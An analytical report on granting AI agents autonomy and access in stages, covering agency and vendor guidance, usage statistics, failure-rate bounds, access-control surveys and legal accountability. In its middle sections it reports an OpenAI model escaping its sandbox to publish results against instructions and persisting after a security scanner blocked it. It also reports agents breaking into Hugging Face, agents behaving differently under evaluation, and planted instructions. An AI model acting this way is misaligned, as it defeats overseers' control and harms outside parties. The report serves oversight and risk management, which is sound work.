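The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises deployers to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, evaluate the agent continuously, and roll back both when it fails. Six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued the guidance jointly, and CISA announced it in May.

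OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate", a review before an agent's reach increases. The security team records how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. It also confirms that someone has approved the added authority and that monitoring and recovery would still work after the change. Before an agent gets broad autonomy, OpenAI wants staff to practise responding to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

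Neither document sets fixed stages or says how much evidence each one needs. A company could apply their advice to the invoice agent like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence that permits it | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Reads invoices and recommends payments, which the clerk makes | The company has listed what the agent can read, and tests with forged invoices show no leaks | The agent opens or discloses data outside its task |
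| Action after approval | Prepares each payment for the clerk to release | Its recommendations match decisions the clerk made without seeing them | It proposes payments the clerk should refuse, or she stops reading them |
| Action within limits | Pays verified suppliers up to a daily cap | Its record is long enough for the cap, and the payment system refuses forbidden payments in tests | Any payment outside its authority, or a new model or tool |
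| Unattended work | Pays overnight, and the clerk checks a sample the next day | A drill shows that staff on call can stop the agent and revoke its credentials | A failed drill, a missed alarm or an action nobody can explain |

The first two stages depend mostly on the agent's judgement, and the last two increasingly on the limits set on it and the people overseeing it. For example, an agent that has made 10,000 correct payments isn't ready to work overnight if nobody can revoke its credentials until morning.

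The agencies are stricter than OpenAI about how much autonomy deployers should give agents. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they want deployers to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A strict reading would probably limit the invoice agent to making suggestions, since paying suppliers is neither low-risk nor easy to undo. OpenAI, which sells agents, expects deployers to consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that the limits work.

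Putting reversibility first can mean accepting a slower process. For example, the payment system could hold every payment until the following afternoon. Suppliers would wait a day longer, but the clerk could cancel a bad payment before the money left.

A task that looks low-risk can still include an action that is hard to undo. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that a user asked to book gym classes in Australia. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. The harm was small, but the case is a reason to assess each action separately, even when the task is trivial.

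An agent's influence can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments. A review before each planned expansion would have missed this because the expansion was unplanned, so the company also needs to review permissions at regular intervals.

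### How users extend autonomy in practice

People also give agents more autonomy when no organisation sets stages for them. In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

The figures may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people eventually changing that setting. Closer attention could explain the extra interruptions, but Anthropic notes that harder tasks would also cause them. The Decoder's *AI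 agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%).

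These figures are rough. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Even 0.8% is one call in 125, and a busy agent can make 125 calls in an hour.

### Can models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar claims. All three companies earn more when customers delegate more to agents.

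Anthropic bases part of its case on a comparison with METR's tests, from which METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while Anthropic's measures how long Claude runs. If Claude finished five hours of human work in 42 minutes, the same gap would appear even though the user had given it all the autonomy it could use. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable and that METR's tests have no real-world consequences.

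Anthropic also studied its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention was compatible with better results, but it could equally be that employees gave Claude more freedom as it improved.

The larger problem is that these measurements mostly concern whether agents finish their work. A deployer also has to know how often an agent does something harmful along the way, and a more persistent agent can finish more tasks while also doing more harm. The overhang is most plausible for code that people can test and discard, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, because checking an agent's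 output in those fields may take a lot of effort.

### What a clean record proves

For a particular job, a deployer can calculate how much a record without failures supports. Suppose each of the invoice agent's payments has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that n payments in a row are all fine is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

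(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last column of this table assumes that the agent makes 40 payments each working day.

| Payments without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | A week and a half |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 weeks |
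| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About three years |

The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the record, and the agent's true rate may be much lower. But an agent that fails one time in 100 has about a one in 20 chance of making 300 payments without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the company would need about 470 payments in total, with only that one failure, to bring the bound back to 1%.

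The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. If the clerk notices only a share c of harmful payments, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (c × n). With 300 payments, the bound is 2% if she notices half of the harmful ones, and about 7% if she notices 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked. The company could therefore learn more from checking a small sample carefully than from thousands of hurried approvals.

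While the clerk still approves payments, the company should count every harmful payment the agent proposes, including those she stops. Otherwise the record measures how well the agent and the clerk do together, which is a poor guide to how the agent would do alone.

### When the record stops counting

The bound applies only while the agent and its work stay the same. Few companies will keep one model for the three years it would take to make 30,000 payments. A new model may make fewer mistakes overall but fail on a kind of invoice that the old one handled well, so a company can't assume that the old model's record applies to the new one.

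The company can rebuild some of the evidence quickly by storing past invoices, adding forgeries and running the new model on all of them in a sandbox. But the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so it would be sensible to return the new model to an earlier stage for a while even if it passes.

An agent's track record is also weaker evidence once it gets a new tool. If the agent gains a tool for editing supplier records, 3,000 clean payments don't show how it will use that tool, or what it could do by combining editing with payment. OpenAI recommends another review whenever an agent gets new tools, data access or autonomy, or runs in a new environment.

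An agent's record on short, supervised tasks may not predict how it will behave when given the autonomy to work on long, unattended ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

An attacker also makes an agent's past record an unreliable guide to its future failure rate. In the refund shop's case, a fraudster who finds a forgery that works will keep using it, and a record of only genuine invoices doesn't show whether the agent would catch it. Tests with planted attacks help, but they bound the failure rate only for attacks like the ones in the test.

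### Anthropic changes a default

Anthropic widened autonomy in stages when it introduced auto mode. It made auto mode the default for its own staff and an option for customers, then spent several months testing whether the mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had chosen a different default might see a prompt asking whether to switch, and settings fixed by a Team administrator stayed in force.

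Enterprise customers, and those using Claude Code through Anthropic's developer platform or cloud providers, still had to turn on auto mode themselves. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change, and it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers "in the coming month". On 22 October it still described the Enterprise change as upcoming and promised to email administrators first. Anthropic doesn't explain why the change took longer than planned.

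The new default, auto mode, gave more autonomy to agents whose users had been approving each action, and less to other users' agents. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with all permission checks bypassed, so moving those users to auto mode would add a check. Auto mode also sets aside any user-created rule broad enough to let the agent run any code.

Individual users and companies can easily reverse the change. A session returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, and an administrator can set another default or disable auto mode. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say what failure rate would lead it to restore manual approval for everyone. Anthropic's safety test used an average user as the comparison for auto mode, so a company whose engineers review actions carefully would need to make its own comparison.

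### OpenAI pauses a model and restores limited access

OpenAI had to restrict an agent's autonomy before restoring some of it. The company had trained a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and around May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to the model and monitored its behaviour.

The model then did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model left its sandbox and published them on GitHub, the place specified in the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on. Earlier models had given up when they reached the sandbox's limits. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already used the method in their own entries, so it could not undo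 the disclosure. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and kept trying after a security scanner blocked it.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because a series of steps can lead to something no user would approve even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to look more closely.

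Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. That judgement seems lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end in its computing environment. The command did no harm only because it timed out. A deployer that rates actions by their worst possible effect might have judged it more severe.

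OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. It didn't say how many runs (n) that covered, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the circumvention rate, such as 3 ÷ n. OpenAI also doesn't say how many situations the replay included, and tests based on past failures may miss new ones.

A day later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its statement about the restored model concerned internal use, so the two are consistent, but the incident shows that a clean record in one setting is little evidence of what an organisation's agents are doing in another.

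### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that no amount of evidence should lead to the final stage, full autonomy. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints people have set. In a less autonomous system, the developer decides what code the agent can use and could, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that creates its own code could open security holes the developer did not foresee, or override human control.

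Mitchell and colleagues examine how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. A more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance, but errors also build up over several steps, and people have fewer chances to stop a breach of privacy or security. The researchers find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

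Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They reject the idea that it should lapse after some period, because they think several of the risks will persist. But they define full autonomy differently, and much of the dispute depends on the definition. Suppose the invoice agent pays every invoice while a clerk only watches the log and holds an off-switch.

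| Source | What full autonomy means | Does this invoice agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Writing and running its own code beyond set constraints | No |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Developing its own objectives without responsible human oversight | No |
| *Defining AI Agents* | Performing all tasks without oversight or control | No |
| Feng and colleagues | The highest of five levels, at which the user only observes | Yes |

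*Defining AI Agents* can therefore report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues' highest level describes products that companies already sell. Mitchell and colleagues' definition is also unclear about coding agents. Their table of levels classes any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include Claude Code and Codex. Their text adds the condition that the code goes beyond set constraints, which would exclude a coding agent that stays inside its sandbox. The definition in the text is easier to defend, because the danger they describe comes from agents escaping human limits.

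Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. This weakens any argument that better models must lead to full autonomy, but it doesn't show that full autonomy would be safe. They suggest issuing "autonomy certificates" that others could use to assess an agent's risks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues for grading autonomy, because one standard for very different agents would create needless barriers for some and leave gaps in the oversight of others.

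Other people see reasons to build fully autonomous systems. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the arguments that such systems could help people understand human intelligence, offset human error and, if they became generally intelligent, help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They respond that people should keep some control even over a generally intelligent system. Adewumi and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Liu and colleagues for fully autonomous AI, and object that such AI would inherit the faults of existing systems.

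The claim that risk rises with autonomy doesn't settle how much autonomy to give an agent, because the benefits can rise too. Mitchell and colleagues support their position by reasoning about each value, but they don't measure how much harm or benefit each added degree of autonomy brings. Their case is strongest where a mistake could be catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons, because no likely saving would justify the risk. It is much weaker against letting the invoice agent pay bills overnight, provided the payment system caps the losses and the agent can't change the cap. The Five Eyes agencies similarly say that deployers should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

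Declining to build fully autonomous agents would also leave part of the problem unsolved. Mitchell and colleagues all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months after the paper appeared. OpenAI had not meant to give those agents the freedom that the paper warns about, but they escaped from the isolated environment it had put them in.

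## Why do organisations grant more access than they can oversee?

Surveys suggest that many organisations grant agents access first and work out how to oversee it later. Staged autonomy, by contrast, assumes that a deployer knows what its agents can do and gives them more access only when the evidence supports it.

### What the surveys found

In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by the security company Illumio, 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. While 84% said they could see how AI accesses data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

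Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it benefits if companies conclude that their agents have too much access. The 70% also doesn't measure how much freedom these organisations gave their agents. A company that stopped requiring approval for one kind of routine email counts the same as one that stopped requiring it for payments. People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have inflated the 62%.

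Survey answers about oversight depend heavily on the question asked. The identity-security company SailPoint surveyed 353 IT professionals in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Love and hate*. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) reports that survey's result on auditing. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* covers a survey by Rubrik, which sells data-protection software.

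| Sponsor | Respondents | What they claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 | Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| SailPoint | 353 | Ability to track and audit all data that agents use or share | 52% |
| Illumio | 1,100 | Ability to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Rubrik | Over 1,600 | Full visibility into the agents they run | 23% |

The 84% and 49% figures can both be true, because a company can know which systems its agent can reach without recording everything it does there. But only a record of the agent's actions would help the company investigate an incident.

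ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, sells AI training and certificates but not access controls. In its survey of more than 3,400 people (ISACA, 2026), 36% said that people approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% that people review selected actions or patterns afterwards, and 11% that people step in only after an alert, while 20% didn't know. More than half (56%) didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. ISACA asked about current practice and Illumio about change over a year, so the percentages aren't comparable, but both surveys suggest that a lot of AI activity goes ahead without prior approval.

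Some organisations also overestimate how tightly they have limited their agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The research surveyed only 202 people, and Cequence sells protection for agents.

### Needed permissions are hard to know in advance

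*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common kind of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (code project) that its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. But the next task might be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. The user can either issue a new token each time the assistant needs different access or issue a single broad token at the start.

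Software can predict an agent's permissions from a description of its task, but not very accurately. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 100 office tasks at a fictional company, with 15 possible permissions.

| Model | Tasks given a permission they didn't need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |
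| RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained on 500 tasks | 23% | 21% |

Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (broadly, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

Imperfect prediction still removed a lot of unnecessary access. Restricting agents to their department's permissions removed 28% of the access, weighted by risk, and adding the smaller model's predictions removed 84%. The 84% includes some permissions the tasks needed, and real work may be harder to predict than these tasks.

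Deployers can't rely on agents to choose the narrower option. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time.

Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Help Net Security that organisations put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Explicitly defining what an agent may do ranked last among the controls in Illumio's survey. Only a quarter of respondents named it as one of their two main controls, even though most agreed that limiting access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

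### Agents inherit their users' access

A company that lets an agent use an employee's login can avoid listing the agent's permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 31% said their organisations let agents operate under human identities and 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

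Employees usually have far more access than they use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of their permissions. Much of the unused access belonged to people who barely used an application, but even active users used only 17% of their permissions. The report also found that 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

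These figures come from usage records, so they are better evidence than survey opinions, but Oso and its partner Cyera both sell access-management products. A permission that goes unused for ninety days may still be needed, for example by an accountant at the end of the year. The data also cover only what agents could do with these logins and don't record their actual use of them.

Oso explains that administrators grant permissions to unblock a project or run a report and then never revoke them. Many applications also bundle permissions. In some of the Salesforce systems in the data, nearly 30% of users had administrator rights, compared with around 5% in many organisations.

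Unused permissions were common before agents, but an agent may try a permission that its user would never think of using, or use one because of a planted instruction. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents should therefore have less access than the people they work for.

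Borrowed logins also make oversight harder. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. If the invoice agent uses the clerk's login, the payment log shows her name whether she or the agent made the payment.

### Access that outlives the task

An accounts department might let its invoice agent read payroll records for a year-end check. In January somebody has to remember to remove that access. An administrator who removes it may break something and get the blame, whereas leaving it causes no visible problem. The training organisation SANS found a similar fear about replacing the credentials that software uses to log in. According to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, 92% of organisations don't replace them every 90 days, often because they worry that a change could cause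 downtime.

Many organisations can't automatically remove AI access when a session ends. In a survey by Delinea, which sells access management, 42% of IT and security leaders said they couldn't do this, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports that 40% of developers surveyed by 1Password, a password-management company, said they gave agents persistent access.

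Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their credentials and connections, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). Some may have been waiting for a quarterly job, but that is less likely for the 44% that had not run in 180 days. About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the organisation. Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, said nobody removes an unused agent's access "because in most companies nobody owns it".

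Limiting an agent's access at the start can still leave it able to reach functions it has finished using. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit of exposure for each step at which an agent can still reach a function it has no further use for. It compares three ways of granting access without withdrawing it. Full access added 91.33 units from functions the agent never needed, which narrower access avoided. But all three had the same 13 units from functions the agent had finished using. Only withdrawing access to each function after its last use would have removed those.

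### Staff who work around the limits

OpenAI warned that strict limits can push employees towards less governed tools, but gave no figures. Anthropic's settings data from June 2026 show something similar within Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed, and about half of command-line users had written their own allow rules, most of them very broad. Five per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent.

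These users loosened the settings of an approved tool rather than switching to an unapproved one. The data don't include their reasons, and some may have been working in a sandbox where a bypass did little harm. Gusto's experience gives some evidence that frustration matters. The company adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

Surveys suggest that unapproved use is common too. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems at some point. Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control* cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither figure shows that strict limits caused the unapproved use. Employees may skip approval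 because it takes weeks, because they don't know whom to ask, or because they prefer another product. A better test would compare the use of unapproved tools before and after a company tightened its limits.

In Cequence's survey, 67.8% of organisations said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). The team waiting for an agent sees the delay but not any harm it may have prevented.

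### Who gains and who pays

The people who choose an agent's access may not be the ones who pay when something goes wrong. For example, a customer service team might have three options for its agent. The figures are invented and are in thousands of pounds a year.

| Agent's access | Time saved | Company's expected loss | Customers' expected loss | Company's net gain | Net gain including customers |
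|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one customer's record at a time | 40 | 2 | 3 | 38 | 35 |
| Read all records | 60 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Read and change all records | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 | −10 |

A team that counts only its own time would choose the widest access. The company does best with a middle level of access, because it also pays for incidents. If customers' losses counted as much as the company's own, the narrowest access would be best.

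Competition can change the company's choice. Suppose a rival answers customers faster because its agent has the widest access, and the company will lose £15,000 a year in business unless it does the same. The middle option is now worth £35,000 to the company and the widest £40,000, so it chooses the widest. If the company had to compensate customers in full, it would choose the narrowest access even with this rival. That option would leave it £20,000 ahead, compared with £15,000 for the middle option and a £10,000 loss for the widest.

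Real companies bear some of their customers' losses through lost business and reputation, so the gap is usually smaller than this. People and organisations that aren't customers have less influence because they can't take their business elsewhere. The Australian and Indian organisations whose systems AI companies' agents entered were in this position.

Another Delinea survey provides some evidence of this pressure. Of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, 90% said their organisations pressed security teams to loosen identity controls for AI (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams*). The figure doesn't show how strong the pressure was or how often security teams gave way. Delinea also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells this kind of control.

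### Putting a price on access

One response is to make access cost something. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving each agent a budget that refills over time and charging it for every minute that it holds extra access. The charge for each permission is

power × closeness to a forbidden combination × repetition

In the example, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Closeness is 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already includes. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a session with two of the three properties has s = 2/3, so the charge triples. The system refuses the third property regardless of the budget. Repetition starts near 1 and rises as the agent keeps making requests.

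In a worked example, an agent fixing a failing build waits until minute 46 to ask for write access and gives it up six minutes later. The task uses 93 units of the agent's budget. Taking read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. Later, a planted instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another. It gets access to eight, but the budget can't cover a ninth, and the owner then sees the next 22 requests as a single alert.

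Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the design, and they accept that the weights are arbitrary. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. Employees in earlier schemes had a reason to save their budgets because overspending could lead to an audit, but the threat of an audit wouldn't deter an agent. The budget would also limit the agent and not the team that deployed it, so the company would still have to stop the team from asking for a bigger budget whenever the agent ran out.

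### Who is accountable in law?

The law affects how much of the customers' loss the company has to pay. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that regulators and courts consistently hold organisations responsible for the actions of agents they deploy. He didn't cite a case, but a 2024 Canadian decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, supports his claim. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent can also act.

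The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for deployers cover only "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Deployers of these systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They would probably apply to an agent that screens CVs but not to one that only pays invoices. EU data protection law already applies to either agent if it handles personal data.

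Financial companies face stricter expectations about who is personally responsible. Nandakumara says the UK's senior managers regime and Australia's financial regulator, APRA, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. The UK regime, which is binding and predates agents, makes senior managers answerable for the parts of the business they run, so someone at a bank must answer for an agent's mistakes even if no rule mentions agents.

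The Five Eyes agencies' advice, Singapore's framework and OWASP's lists are guidance, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. However, a court or regulator might consider them when judging whether a company took reasonable care.

Responsibility within companies is often unclear. When ISACA asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% didn't know. Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the agent responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for the agent's limits. In the customer service example, charging the company's losses to the team's manager would make the middle option her best choice. She would have a reason to choose the narrowest option only if the company also had to pay for its customers'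 losses.
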